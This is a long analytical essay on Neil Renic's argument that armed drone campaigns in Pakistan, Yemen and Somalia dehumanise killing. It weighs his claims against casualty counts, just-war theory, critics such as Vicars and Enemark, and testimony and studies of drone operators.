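# Neil Renic's "A Gardener's Vision": the argument that armed drones dehumanise killing

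## The article, its author and the drone campaigns it addresses

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons and has no one on board. Its crew flies it from a distance, often from another continent. Neil Renic, a scholar of international relations, argues that killing this way damages each side's recognition of the other as human, which limits on war have long depended on. Without that recognition, in his view, the restraint that soldiers have shown their enemies loses its basis.

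*A Gardener's Vision: UAVs and the Dehumanisation of Violence* (Renic, 2018) appeared in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London (volume 60, number 6, pages 57 to 72, dated 2 November 2018). A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone. In the one-sentence abstract, Renic claims that a "shared recognition of humanity between enemies" has historically been a precondition of restraint in battle, and that drones undermine this recognition. Someone might agree that restraint needs such recognition but doubt that drones erode it, since drone crews spend so long watching the people they kill. It could also be that drones do erode it, but that restraint comes mostly from discipline, law and fear of reprisal.

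Renic came to drones through his doctorate at the University of Queensland, which he finished in 2018. According to IFSH, the peace research institute in Hamburg where he worked from 2019 to 2022, it concerned the moral right to kill in war and how far that right holds when some states can kill with little or no physical risk to their own forces. He then went to the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, where he is still a fellow, and now lectures in ethics at the University of New South Wales in Canberra. His UNSW profile also lists him as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who press for limits on military robots.

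The *Survival* article is one of several papers from the end of Renic's doctorate, including one on justified killing and one on heroism. Renic (2020) then reworked the thesis into a book, *Asymmetric killing*, which has a section called "A Gardener's Vision of War". The book's central term, "radical asymmetry", means warfare in which one party faces almost no physical risk anywhere in the conflict zone. Renic's later work, some of it with the political theorist Elke Schwarz, deals with autonomous weapons.

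### The campaigns

American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia prompted Renic's argument. In the book he singles out these countries because the United States struck there without a significant military presence on the ground. In Afghanistan and Iraq, drones were usually one weapon among many in wars where American soldiers also went on patrol and could die. A militant in rural Yemen had no American soldier within reach. Pakistan fits this distinction least well, since some of the fighters the United States targeted there with drones crossed the border to attack American troops in Afghanistan.

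The strikes also had an unusual legal status. War and law enforcement each have internationally agreed rules, but according to *Enduring problem of grey drone violence*, successive US administrations were apparently unwilling or unable to place their strikes outside war zones under either set. Calhoun (2018), in *Totalitarian Tendencies in Drone Strikes by States*, writes that legal scholars worried that killing people "outside areas of active hostilities" broke international law, while the government maintained that targeted killing was different from assassination and continued the strikes. The people targeted therefore had neither the trial a suspect would get nor a soldier's chance to surrender.

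### How a strike worked

The crew and the aircraft were in different places, as Geographical Imaginations' *Death and the Contemporary* explains for the Reaper, one of the main armed models. The Reaper's operational range is about 1,850 kilometres, so a launch and recovery team has to work in or near the theatre of operations. A crew in the continental United States or, for British aircraft, at an air base in Lincolnshire runs the mission itself.

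Most of the work was watching. Analysts recorded where a man slept, whom he met, and which roads he took and when, to build up what the military calls a pattern of life. The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare* (2021) recounts a case from a book by Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer who drew on hundreds of interviews with drone operators. In that case, an intelligence analyst on the CIA's drone programme was part of a team that watched one "high-value target" 24 hours a day for six months before the strike.

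For a named target like this one, intelligence officials assembled a case against the man and nominated him, and more senior officials approved or rejected the nomination. The level of approval required varied over the years. The rules for strikes outside war zones dated from Barack Obama's presidency and stayed largely secret, and at one later point such strikes needed White House permission, pending an internal review. After approval, the crew waited until it could hit the target and, ideally, nobody else. It then fired, and often kept the camera on the site afterwards.

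That sequence describes a targeted killing, the planned killing of a selected person who is not in the attacker's custody. The attacker starts with a name and uses surveillance to find the man and confirm his identity. In a signature strike, the attacker selects people by their behaviour. The crew does not know who they are, but something they do, such as carrying weapons in a group or training at a suspected camp, matches what the attacker takes to be the conduct of fighters. The intelligence behind a targeted killing can be wrong about a particular person, but a signature strike has no identified target, so its accuracy depends on how the crew and its commanders interpret what they see.

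That reading went badly wrong in Kabul in August 2021, when an American crew spent several hours following Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid organisation. The Intercept reports that the crew did not know his identity and mistook ordinary errands, such as loading water containers into his car, for preparations for a suicide bombing. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, and the military at first insisted that it had hit a terrorist. Unlike the routine signature strikes over Pakistan, this one was meant to stop what commanders thought was an imminent attack, but it too relied on inferring guilt from behaviour.

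Over time the campaigns also targeted people of lower rank. Officials had first justified targeted killing as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that this standard slipped as the killing became routine.

### How many people died

The best-known public count comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that, according to Airwars' *The Covert Drone Wars Archive*, monitored covert American strikes in the three countries from 2010 to 2019. Fielding-Smith and Serle (2015), in *Monthly drone report, May 2015*, give its running totals from the start of each campaign:

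| Country | First month covered | Drone strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | June 2004 | 417 | 2,456–3,962 | 423–962 |
| Yemen | November 2002 | 97–117 | 453–673 | 65–97 |
| Somalia | January 2007 | 9–13 | 23–105 | 0–5 |

In total, there were between 523 and 547 strikes and between about 2,900 and 4,700 deaths, the great majority of them in Pakistan. The ranges are wide because the Bureau had to work from outside, comparing press reports, leaked documents, court papers and field investigations that often disagreed. In Pakistan, civilians could have made up anywhere from about a tenth to nearly two fifths of the dead. The true share probably lies well within that range, but even the lowest estimate is hard to reconcile with American officials' assurances, at various times, that there were few or no civilian deaths.

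Serle and Purkiss (2017) reported that American air strikes in Yemen and Somalia jumped in 2017, Donald Trump's first year as president. *The Limits of Recognition* cites a BBC count of 2,243 strikes in Trump's first two years, a period that ends roughly when Renic's article appeared. That count does not belong in the table because it includes Afghanistan, where the United States was still fighting an open war.

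The US government eventually published its own figures. A Bureau article republished by Transcend compares them with the Bureau's count for January 2009 to the end of 2015. The government acknowledged 473 counter-terrorism strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya and said they had killed between 64 and 116 "non-combatants". The Bureau's range for civilians was 380 to 801, about six times as high. Their minimum totals for all people killed were close, at 2,436 for the White House and 2,753 for the Bureau, so they disagreed mainly about how many of the dead were civilians.

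### The terms of the argument

That disagreement depends on the meaning of *combatant*. A combatant is a participant in war whom the enemy may attack, but who also has rights, including the right to have a surrender accepted. So an official who calls a dead man a combatant is saying that the killing was permissible, but is also placing him among people to whom the attacker has obligations.

*Liability* is the moral counterpart of the first half of that status. A person is liable to be killed when he has lost, through his role or conduct, the ordinary protection against being killed. Philosophers of war disagree about whether putting on a uniform is enough to make someone liable or whether liability depends on what he has done. On either view, the question is harder when the man has no uniform and his name is unknown.

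*Reciprocal risk* is the condition in which each side in a war can physically endanger the other. Renic applies the term to whole forces rather than individual soldiers. Soldiers asleep in a barracks endanger nobody at that moment, but they belong to an army that does. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* explains that, for Renic, this collective danger makes them permissible targets. A sniper who is personally safe doesn't remove reciprocal risk as long as the rest of his army is exposed. Renic thinks a state that fights only with drones does.

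*Dehumanisation* means regarding or treating people as less than human, so that ordinary moral limits do not seem to protect them. Renic and Schwarz take their version from Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied mass violence and saw dehumanisation as one of the processes that weaken people's usual inhibitions against killing. It need not involve hatred. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, distinguishes an animalistic form, which likens people to beasts and involves contempt and disgust, from a mechanistic form, which reduces them to objects or data and involves indifference. Someone who accuses drone crews of dehumanisation could mean either form, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

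### The case for drones

Critics of drones had to answer serious arguments for using them. The strikes also had strong support among Americans, according to a Pew poll noted in the Bureau's report for May 2015.

Part of the case for drones is their precision. A guided missile that destroys one car does far less damage than an artillery barrage or a ground assault on a village, and Lushenko lists the hope of reducing harm to bystanders among the reasons the United States turned to drones after 2001. But precision only helps if the crew has identified the target correctly. Renic and Schwarz cite an analysis in which the researcher Larry Lewis attributes close to half the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan, with all types of weapon, to misidentification.

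Defenders of drones reply that a drone can stay over a target, which is probably their best point. An RAF pilot who had flown conventional strike aircraft before he moved to Reapers told Geographical Imaginations that "the real difference" was persistence, because it let a crew build up a very detailed picture. A fast-jet crew may have minutes over a target, while a drone crew can watch for days, check its assumptions and choose when to strike. One contractor on a Reaper crew, whose account appears in Phelps's book, described watching a confirmed target at home with his wife and children and striking only when the man was far from the house, harming no one else. The Kabul strike is the obvious counterexample, because the crew watched for hours and misread more innocent acts as it did so. Persistence gives a crew the means to correct a mistake, but whether the crew does so depends on what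 it is inclined to see.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and the best-known defender of drones on moral grounds, argues that using them is obligatory as well as permissible because they let leaders avoid exposing their own people to unnecessary risk. He reasons that if a mission is justified, and a drone can carry it out as well as a pilot in a cockpit could, a commander who sends the pilot endangers a life needlessly. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* questions this on the grounds that if operators suffer moral injury, lasting damage from having done something they feel was wrong, then sending drones instead of troops replaces some of the physical risk with psychological risk. That weakens Strawser's argument but doesn't defeat it, since most people would still prefer moral injury to death.

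Strawser's duty also applies only if the mission is justified. Renic had examined in his doctorate whether an attacker's complete safety might itself undermine the justification for killing. If it does, a commander cannot justify a killing by pointing out that nobody on his own side was hurt.

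## Why seeing a target as a threat differs from seeing a combatant

An attacker who is justified in killing someone may still owe him something. Soldiers may shoot an enemy who is asleep, but they have to stop if he surrenders. Renic's *Survival* article concerns what becomes of such obligations when the attackers are in no danger themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Restraint in battle has depended on each side recognising the other as human.
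2. Shared danger helped to sustain that recognition, because each side faced people who were fighting back.
3. A state that fights only with drones has no share in the danger, so for its forces killing becomes the removal of hazards.
4. People who count only as hazards lose their standing as enemies with rights, and restraint towards them weakens.

The article's abstract gives the starting premise and the claim that drones undermine recognition. The steps about danger reconstruct how the two connect, based on Renic's book, where he argues that radical asymmetry dehumanises the weaker party.

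Those steps are also the easiest to doubt, because shared danger can produce hatred as easily as respect. Germany and the Soviet Union were each in mortal danger from the other between 1941 and 1945, and millions of prisoners died. Renic therefore needs a more modest claim, perhaps that soldiers find it harder to forget that their enemies are people when those enemies can shoot back or capture them.

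*The Limits of Recognition* also questions the starting premise. It criticises some anti-drone activists, who try to make operators see the humanity of their targets, for presuming that operators have a latent goodness which only needs awakening. People often kill others whom they know to be human. But Renic calls recognition a precondition of restraint, so his claim allows that soldiers may recognise an enemy's humanity and still show no restraint.

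The gardener in the title suggests dehumanisation through indifference, since someone weeding a flower bed doesn't hate the weeds. A good gardener may weed patiently and with great care, but only for the sake of the other plants. The work never ends, because more weeds come up, and nothing a weed does could oblige the gardener to stop. This indifference is closer to what Lushenko calls mechanistic dehumanisation than to the animalistic kind, although calling people weeds can also express contempt.

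Earlier theorists drew a similar contrast when they tried to define war. Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, quotes the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, for whom war was a collision between two hostile forces and never "the action of a living power upon an inanimate mass". The German theorist Carl Schmitt thought an opponent with no chance of victory becomes "nothing more than an object of violent measures". Renic adds a claim about how the people doing the killing come to regard the people they kill.

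### A man watched for ten days

In an invented case, a drone crew in Nevada watches a man in a mountain village, in a country where the United States has no troops. For three days he carries a rifle, and he twice meets someone analysts believe is a militant commander. On the fourth day he leaves the rifle at his father's house and doesn't carry it again. He repairs a wall, goes to market and drives his mother to a clinic. On the tenth day he is walking alone on an open road, and the crew has a clear shot.

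| Question | If the crew sees a combatant | If the crew sees a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Is he a fighter? | He must be one before anyone may attack him | It matters as evidence of what he might do |
| Has he stopped fighting? | If he has left for good, he regains his protection | The danger is lower, but perhaps not low enough |
| Could he surrender? | The attacker must accept a surrender | The question drops out |
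| Is he the right man? | The crew must check | The crew must check |
| Who is near him? | The crew must limit harm to bystanders | The crew must limit harm to bystanders |

A crew that sees only a threat still has plenty to be careful about, and it could spend all ten days on the last two questions. But if the crew sees the man as a combatant, his week without a rifle is evidence that he has left the fight, and if he has, he is entitled to be left alone. If it sees him as a threat, that week only lowers its estimate of the risk, and nothing he does can settle the matter because he could always pick the rifle up again.

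Whether the crew sees the man as a threat or as a combatant, surrender is a problem, because he doesn't know anyone is watching him and has nobody to surrender to. A crew that sees him as a combatant would at least recognise this problem, and might ask whether the local police could arrest him. If friendly troops were in the next valley, the crew could in principle direct him to them.

Being seen as a combatant can be worse for the target, though. If the man was a combatant, an enemy would have been allowed to kill him in his sleep on the second night, with the rifle beside his bed, whether or not he was planning anything. Someone who kills only to stop threats should need more reason than that. According to The Strategy Bridge, Barack Obama and members of his administration justified strikes on individuals by the direct and significant threat those individuals posed to Americans. That standard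 is stricter than the ordinary rule in war only if "threat" keeps its ordinary meaning. Renic's book has a section on how the concept expanded as the United States went after lower-ranking people. The gardener's attitude becomes much more likely once a threat means anyone who might one day be dangerous.

Van der Linden (2016) suggests in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* that the long surveillance before a strike, together with the operators' distance from the place they attack, may be part of what makes drone killing wrong in itself. The example gives some reason to doubt this, because a crew that had watched for only three days would have seen only the rifle and the meetings. Surveillance seems objectionable mainly when the crew gathers evidence that a man has stopped fighting and then disregards it.

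### The argument of *Asymmetric Killing*

In his book, Renic makes a separate argument about whether the attacker is justified in killing at all. He considers three accounts of why killing in war is permissible and claims that they all assume reciprocal risk between whole forces, a kind of risk he calls structural. Paul Vicars, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge while a fellow at the US Air War College, explains how Renic applies this claim to each account.

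Conventionalists, represented in Renic's paper by the philosopher Michael Walzer, hold that soldiers may kill one another because of their status, so an army cook in uniform is as open to attack as a machine-gunner. Marking out a whole class of people before a war begins makes sense if that class will be dangerous to the other side. Renic argues that when the other side has nobody within their reach, the basis for declaring the whole class liable to attack in advance is in doubt.

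Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan deny that status alone makes someone liable to be killed, and ask what each individual has done. In practice, they usually hold much the same people liable as conventionalists do. Renic thinks they can do this only by assuming that enemy fighters contribute to a danger, and that radical asymmetry undermines this assumption. This looks like the weakest part of his case. A militant preparing a bomb for a market in his own country threatens people who have no drones, so a revisionist can hold him liable even if the drone crew faces no risk. Renic's argument is stronger for a courier or village guard who has joined an armed group but threatens nobody in particular.

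Contractarians treat the rules of war as a bargain. Each side lets the other attack its soldiers, and both accept limits to avoid total war. Under radical asymmetry, one side lets its fighters be attacked and receives only permission to attack soldiers it cannot reach, so it is hard to see why that side would agree.

None of these arguments depends on what drone crews think of their targets. If Renic is right, a crew could mourn every man it killed and still lack the justification soldiers ordinarily have. A crew could also be fully justified in killing a man it regarded as a weed. Vicars points out that the dehumanisation claim does not follow from the book's main argument. Philosophers can assess the argument about justification by reasoning about the rules, but they need evidence about real attackers to know whether drones dehumanise.

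Renic also infers that a weaker side that can't reach any soldiers will turn to attacking civilians. Vicars replies that the causation may run the other way, since the United States used drones against these groups because they were already attacking civilians. He is clearly right about al-Qaeda, whose attacks of September 2001 came before the drone campaigns. The strikes might still have made such attacks more frequent, but Vicars says Renic supports this part of the argument more with logic than with evidence.

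Vicars admired the history in Renic's book but thought that its main argument confused a question of definition with a moral one. He argues that if drone-only killing lacks the mutual danger that belongs to war, then it isn't war, and people should stop defending it with the rules of war. The rules themselves would be undamaged, because he sees no way for an activity outside war to make them incoherent. He suggests that the strikes are better understood as international policing, which is roughly how he reads the Obama administration's talk of threats to Americans.

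The administration that justified strikes by the threat each person posed also published a count of the "non-combatants" the strikes had killed, a category that belongs to war. If officials rely on the permissions of war when they count the dead, and on self-defence when they explain the choice of target, other governments may learn to do the same. Renic ends the book by warning that other states could acquire this advantage and use it against whomever they label criminal. The rules could lose their force this way. That possibility would be a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the rules are incoherent.

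Vicars is also sceptical about dehumanisation. He says that soldiers with other weapons dehumanise their enemies too, that some people are more prone to it than others, and that a small amount may be necessary for anyone who has to kill. Renic's evidence comes from American policy, policymakers' comments and the experience of one airman. Vicars thinks Renic would need to show that drones lead to so much more dehumanisation that operators "wantonly kill without justification".

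That test seems too demanding, because someone with a gardener's attitude needn't kill wantonly. The worry is about people who kill according to procedure and never ask whether the target has stopped fighting. But Vicars is right that Renic has to show a difference between drones and other weapons, and a few remarks by officials aren't enough to show it.

### Snipers, bomber crews and police

Snipers and bomber crews also killed people who had little chance of hitting back. Renic accepts that the imbalance in both cases was severe enough to raise doubts about whether the killing was permissible. He regards those controversies as resolved because the opposing forces still put each other at risk. He expects soldiers to accept drones too, as their ideas of honourable fighting have adapted to every earlier weapon of this kind. A change in military culture wouldn't resolve his remaining objection,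 which concerns what attackers owe the people they kill.

The Kosovo war of 1999 is a harder case for Renic. NATO fought it almost entirely from the air and lost nobody in combat, and his book treats the campaign as a forerunner of radical asymmetry. Serbian forces shot down two American aircraft, so the pilots faced some risk, but it is hard to believe that recognising an enemy as human depends on the difference between a tiny risk and none. Renic could say that the danger to recognition grows gradually as the attacker's risk falls, in which case drones are the far end of a long trend and some piloted bombing has the same problem.

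Enemark draws the boundary differently, asking only that people on both sides run some physical risk while they use violence. He thinks it is too demanding to require that opposing fighters directly threaten each other. A bomber crew might crash and a submarine crew might drown, so both are at war even if no enemy can reach them. A drone operator in Nevada runs no such risk, but Enemark allows that the operator can share in danger vicariously by firing to protect troops or civilians under immediate threat. He does not count the ground crews who launch the aircraft, or the spies who find the targets, since they aren't the ones who kill.

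The idea of vicarious risk is useful because it explains why a strike in support of a patrol seems so different from a strike on a man walking home. The appeal to crashing and drowning is less convincing. An accident has nothing to do with the enemy, and it is unclear why a pilot's chance of engine failure should affect what he may do to people on the ground. Renic's version at least concerns danger from the enemy, but it leaves open whose danger counts. Somali and African Union soldiers were fighting al-Shabaab on the ground while American drones attacked it. If the risk to those soldiers counts as risk to the drone crews' side, the war in Somalia was less asymmetric than it looks to a crew in Nevada.

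A defender of drones might reply that a person who has made himself liable to be killed stays liable, however safe the killer is. This objection is a serious problem for *Asymmetric Killing* when there is good evidence about the individual, as with the man preparing the bomb, but it is weaker when the attacker relies on membership of a group. In an ordinary war, membership can stand in for evidence about each person because the group as a whole is dangerous to the attacker. Renic denies that it can do so when the attacker is out of reach. The objection barely affects the gardener argument, because even if the man in the village was liable on the third day, he might not have been on the tenth, and a liable man may still surrender.

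Police work raises a different problem for Renic's claim that recognition rests on shared risk. Officers regularly stop dangerous people, few of whom could endanger the police force as a whole, and a decent force does this without treating them as less than human. So recognition seems possible without mutual danger. In policing, the suspect's standing depends on rules that require officers to arrest him if they can and to use lethal force only as a last resort. The example does little to help anyone who wants to defend the strikes as policing, because a drone crew can't arrest anybody. By police standards, nobody could justify shooting an unarmed man on an empty road because he had carried a rifle the week before.

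American officials have sometimes justified a killing in terms of both war and policing. In January 2020 a Reaper drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad's airport. In the explanations Enemark collects, the Defense Department called the strike defensive, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo spoke of removing Soleimani "from the battlefield", and President Trump said it would "deliver American justice". Attorney General William Barr called the question of whether an attack was imminent "something of a red herring". Yet few people are more clearly potential combatants than a general in a state's armed forces. Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, found that neither government had seemed to think the two countries were at war, and concluded that the United States had arbitrarily violated Soleimani's right to life.

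### Whether the argument reaches Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use drones in enormous numbers, but in *Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict*, Renic and Christensen (2024) write that the conflict is no "remote war". Many of the drones are small and cheap. A first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers by watching its camera feed, can cost as little as $400 to assemble. Ukrainian reconnaissance operators often work alone or in pairs from forests near the front, and Russian forces prioritise killing them. One Ukrainian soldier called the job one of the most dangerous in the war, because the Russians turn artillery, rocket launchers and tanks on any operator they locate. Attacks also reach places far from the front. In January 2024 Ukraine struck oil and gas refineries up to 900 kilometres inside Russia.

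The war in Ukraine is not radically asymmetric by Renic's definition, so neither of his arguments applies directly, even though drones may now do most of the killing there. According to Andersson and Simon's *Minding the Drone Gap* (2024), Ukraine's military leadership said in May 2024 that drones were killing more soldiers on both sides than anything else. Renic evidently objects to one-sided war rather than to the aircraft. He and Christensen even list lower risk among the advantages that drones could bring to Denmark's armed forces.

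Ukraine allows a rough test of whether mutual danger keeps enemies seeing each other as human, and the signs are not encouraging. The Common Reader's *The Taunting Horror of Drones* describes attack videos that borrow their style from entertainment. In some of them, a soldier takes cover in a hideout, apparently thinking he is safe, and the operator flies the drone in after him. One Reddit user comments, "Really neat set-up."

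The Reddit user is presumably in no danger, so Renic could say that spectators are much like a crew in Nevada. He can't say this of an operator near the front, because Russian or Ukrainian gunners may be trying to find him as he films. The videos don't show how common such callousness is, and people probably share the most striking ones. But if men in danger can treat a killing as material for a video, then danger is only one influence among several, and a distant crew's indifference might come as much from watching through a camera as from being safe.

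## Whether drone killing dehumanises in practice

If drones make people indifferent to those they kill, that should show in how officials and crews talk about their targets and in how crews react to killing them. It might also show in how much killing the public will accept. Researchers and reporters have found plenty of dehumanising language, but also many distressed operators.

### What officials and analysts called their targets

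Renic and Schwarz write that people in the American drone programme sometimes likened targets to weeds and pests, which is very close to the gardener image. They cite Ed Pilkington's 2015 Guardian report on life as a drone operator, headlined "Ever step on ants and never give it another thought?" The question could be callous, or it could be a complaint about what the job does to people. A few phrases like this can show that the attitude existed, but not how many people held it or whether it affected whom they killed.

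In the same year, The Intercept published secret slides on American strikes between 2011 and 2013, with comments from the anonymous intelligence source who leaked them. Analysts tracked people through "selectors", identifiers such as a phone number or an email address. According to the source, the special operations community thought the people it hunted had no rights, dignity or humanity. "They're just a 'selector' to an analyst," he said. He said staff stopped using the target's name at some point in the hunt, and he recalled cases where analysts learned months or years later that the phone they had been following belonged to the target's mother.

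This is almost pure mechanistic dehumanisation, but it is one man's description of other people's attitudes, and he had turned against the programme. The slides are better evidence because they record what the military did. In Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, special operations air strikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom only 35 were the intended targets. The military counted the unidentified dead as combatants only after killing them, when a combatant's rights could no longer help them. It recorded them as "enemies killed in action" and, according to the source, changed the label only if evidence later emerged that they weren't fighters.

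Barack Obama made a related admission in a 2020 television interview that Renic and Schwarz quote. He said the drone programme "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war", that its machinery had become too easy, and that he had to remind everyone involved "this isn't target practice". He went on to credit himself with reforms, so he was also defending his record, but he had no obvious reason to invent the problem. He described carelessness that came from ease, which is closer to Renic's claim than hatred would be.

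Bachman and Holland (2019), in *Lethal sterility*, studied official language more systematically. They compared six speeches from 2010 to 2013, in which Obama and his officials, most of them lawyers, made the legal case for the strikes, with George W. Bush's rhetoric between September 2001 and mid-2003. Bush described terrorists as animals that slithered, hid in holes and had to be smoked out of caves, whereas the later speeches treated them as objects. "Target" and its variants occur more than 100 times in the six speeches, while "targeted killing" occurs once, as a phrase that "some people" use. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, likened a drone strike to surgery that removes a "cancerous tumor", the al-Qaeda member, and spares the healthy tissue, everyone nearby, much as Renic's gardener takes great care over everything except what he removes.

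The comparison is imperfect because Bush was rallying a country after an attack, whereas Obama's officials were mostly addressing lawyers, who ordinarily use "target" for anything a military may attack. Bachman and Holland don't count how often the word appears in legal defences of other weapons. They quote an artillery captain from the 1991 Gulf War who preferred "servicing the target" to talk of killing people, so the vocabulary is older than armed drones. Their study shows that officials used language well suited to indifference, but it doesn't test whether using or hearing that language made anyone more indifferent.

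### What the crews experienced

The testimony of drone crews seems to be evidence against dehumanisation. *Embodiment and Affect in a Digital Age* (Edney-Browne, 2017) collects accounts from former personnel who plainly saw the people on their screens as people. Brandon Bryant watched a man bleed to death from a severed leg until the man's body was the same colour as the ground. Matt Martin realised that two boys on a bicycle were in the path of a missile he had already fired, and remembered carrying his own sister on his handlebars. Heather Linebaugh, who analysed drone footage, kept wondering whether what looked like a weapon in a blurred picture was really a shovel.

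Edney-Browne suggests two reasons why a screen might fail to create emotional distance. People now keep up with friends and partners through maps, messages and location apps, so operators may be used to treating a dot on a screen as a person. They may also come to experience their equipment as part of themselves, which would make it harder to feel that the machine did the killing. She offers both as hypotheses for others to test.

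She also reports the results of several psychological studies of American crews, some of which looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD):

| Study published | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 670 drone pilots and 751 pilots of crewed aircraft | 5% of drone pilots at high risk of PTSD, against 1% of the others |
| 2013 | 709 drone pilots, covering 2003 to 2011 | About 1 in 12 had a mental health diagnosis or counselling, with no significant difference in diagnosis rates from pilots of crewed aircraft |
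| 2014 | 1,084 drone operators | 4.3% reported clinically significant PTSD symptoms |

The 2014 figure is at the low end of the 4 to 18 per cent range for troops returning from the battlefield. The true rates could be higher, since a diagnosis can damage a military career, which gives crews a reason to hide their symptoms. Hiding symptoms might also help explain why the study of symptoms found a gap between drone pilots and other pilots while the study of diagnoses found none.

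But these studies measure distress, and someone can be distressed without dwelling on the humanity of the people he kills. The studies found that long hours and changing shifts contributed to crews' distress. Gregory, in *Drone geographies*, thinks this form of stress comes less from what crews have seen than from what they have done. If he is right, the stress would be good evidence that crews recognise the humanity of the people they kill, but the surveys don't separate guilt from exhaustion.

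Some of the closeness that crews describe is to soldiers on their own side. Paul Rolfe, a former RAF sensor operator who worked on flights over Afghanistan, was talking about hearing the stress in the voices of soldiers on the ground when he told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in *It's very odd* (2014), "You're absolutely there, you're in the fight." Crews flying over rural Yemen usually had no such soldiers to hear, so his experience is a poor guide to the campaigns that worry Renic most.

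Concern for bystanders raises a similar problem. The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy* describes an RAF crew cleared to kill a target in Afghanistan. The sensor operator thought he had glimpsed another person near the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing, and the rules allowed them to fire, but they called off the attack. Their restraint is impressive and counts against the stereotype of the trigger-happy gamer, but it doesn't show how they regarded the man they had been about to kill. Martin's boys were bystanders too, and Linebaugh worried that the dead might have been innocent. Renic's argument concerns what attackers owe an enemy, and the testimony offers less evidence about that.

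Operators' testimony also comes from people who chose to speak publicly. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* draws on operators' books, press interviews and documentaries, and its subtitle refers to "the danger of generalization". These sources may underrepresent former operators who feel nothing about the killing, since they have less reason to write a memoir about it.

Even if the distressed operators are typical, Rebecca Adelman argues in *The Limits of Recognition* that seeing a target's humanity wouldn't stop the killing. One of her examples is an art project in north-western Pakistan, where activists spread out a 60-by-90-foot portrait of a girl who had lost both parents in a strike. They hoped that operators who saw her face would behave differently. Adelman notes that the organisers never checked whether any operator had seen it.

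She thinks the project misunderstands the crews, who probably know that they are killing people and do it anyway. Drone surveillance depends on picking out living humans, so recognising someone as human can be a step towards attacking him. Crews also rarely decide alone whom to kill. Adelman cites an estimate that more than 180 people take part in each strike, and a sensor operator's change of heart may have little effect on what the others want.

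Her point about institutions seems right, and it doesn't depend on what crews feel. Her use of PTSD as proof that crews recognise their targets as human is weaker, because exhaustion could account for some of the distress. But if crews do recognise their targets as human and kill them anyway, the drone hasn't eroded that recognition, and Renic needs another explanation for any lack of restraint in the campaigns.

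### What the public will support

Citizens' tolerance affects how freely a government can strike. Lushenko wrote in November 2025 that nobody had tested whether drones and similar weapons raise public support for force by dehumanising the people they kill. He and his co-authors had recently run an experiment to test this, with a representative sample of Americans and a second sample of Israelis. They varied whether they presented the targets of American drone strikes in words or in pictures, and whether a human operator or a machine made the decision. Lushenko expected images that reduce people to objects to have a stronger effect than words that liken them to animals. His article gives no results or sample sizes, so the experiment can't yet count for or against Renic's argument.

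The earlier experiments that Lushenko summarises are more informative. Changing a target's skin colour, race, sex, gender role or location did not raise Americans' support for a strike. Support was highest in the control groups, whose members learned none of these details. Lushenko takes this to suggest that support depends partly on how much people know about a target. That fits the idea that anonymity makes killing easier to accept, but the summary doesn't rule out that extra detail of any kind may make people hesitate.

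*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone and colleagues, 2025) reports survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. Support for drone strikes fell when the researchers presented them in moral terms. Telling people that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference to support, compared with conventional operations. If safety made people careless about killing, one might expect that information to raise support. But being told in a survey that soldiers are safe is very different from spending years making decisions that put nobody on one's own side in danger, and Renic's argument is mainly about the people who make those decisions.

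It is also hard to measure dehumanisation separately from dislike. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The uniquely powerful impact of explicit, blatant dehumanization*, address the concern that the two usually occur together, making it unclear which one drives support for violence. They study the open denial that a group is human. A gardener's indifference might never take that form, since someone can agree on a questionnaire that Yemenis are fully human and still not care whether an unnamed Yemeni killed in a strike was the intended target.

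### Policy and combat

Renic and Schwarz were aware that crews' testimony posed a difficulty. In a footnote to the "selector" quotation, they write that this dehumanisation "functioned primarily at the policy, rather than the combat, level". They add that many accounts emphasise the intimacy and psychological strain of drone strikes. As an example, they cite the political theorist John Williams's *Distant Intimacy* (2015).

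This reply deals with Bryant and Martin well enough. Officials can run a dehumanising system even if its operators are distressed by the results, because the officials decide who counts as a target. The RAF crew could decline to take a particular shot, but it couldn't take the man off the list. Dehumanisation would probably do more damage among the people who write the lists than among the operators.

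The division between policy and combat is too simple, however. The analysts who stopped using names were neither making policy nor flying aircraft, and the Guardian report that Renic and Schwarz cite for the comparison with pests is about operators. Edney-Browne (2020), in *The Drone Interface*, also found contempt on the operations floor. She interviewed 29 Afghans who had lived under drones and five veterans of the US Air Force's drone programme. One veteran, a technician she calls Wendy, sometimes had to work on the operations floor, where colleagues showed one another videos of strikes. Wendy described "major peer pressure to be hateful against the culture" of Afghanistan and Iraq. She hated the atmosphere and was sometimes close to tears at work. Her account shows both callousness and distress in the same workplace, though five interviews can't show which was more common.

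The footnote also changes what Renic needs to prove. His 2018 abstract is about enemies recognising one another and the restraint in battle that follows. Officials in Washington were never in the battle, and were as safe sending infantry as sending drones. If these officials do most of the dehumanising, Renic has to explain what the drone changed for them.

### Whether the drone is the cause

The American campaigns combined a new aircraft with a policy of hunting individuals, heavy secrecy and, quite possibly, racial hostility. None of the evidence so far properly separates the effects of these factors. The studies of pilots come closest, since they compare drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft, but they measure mental health rather than attitudes to the enemy.

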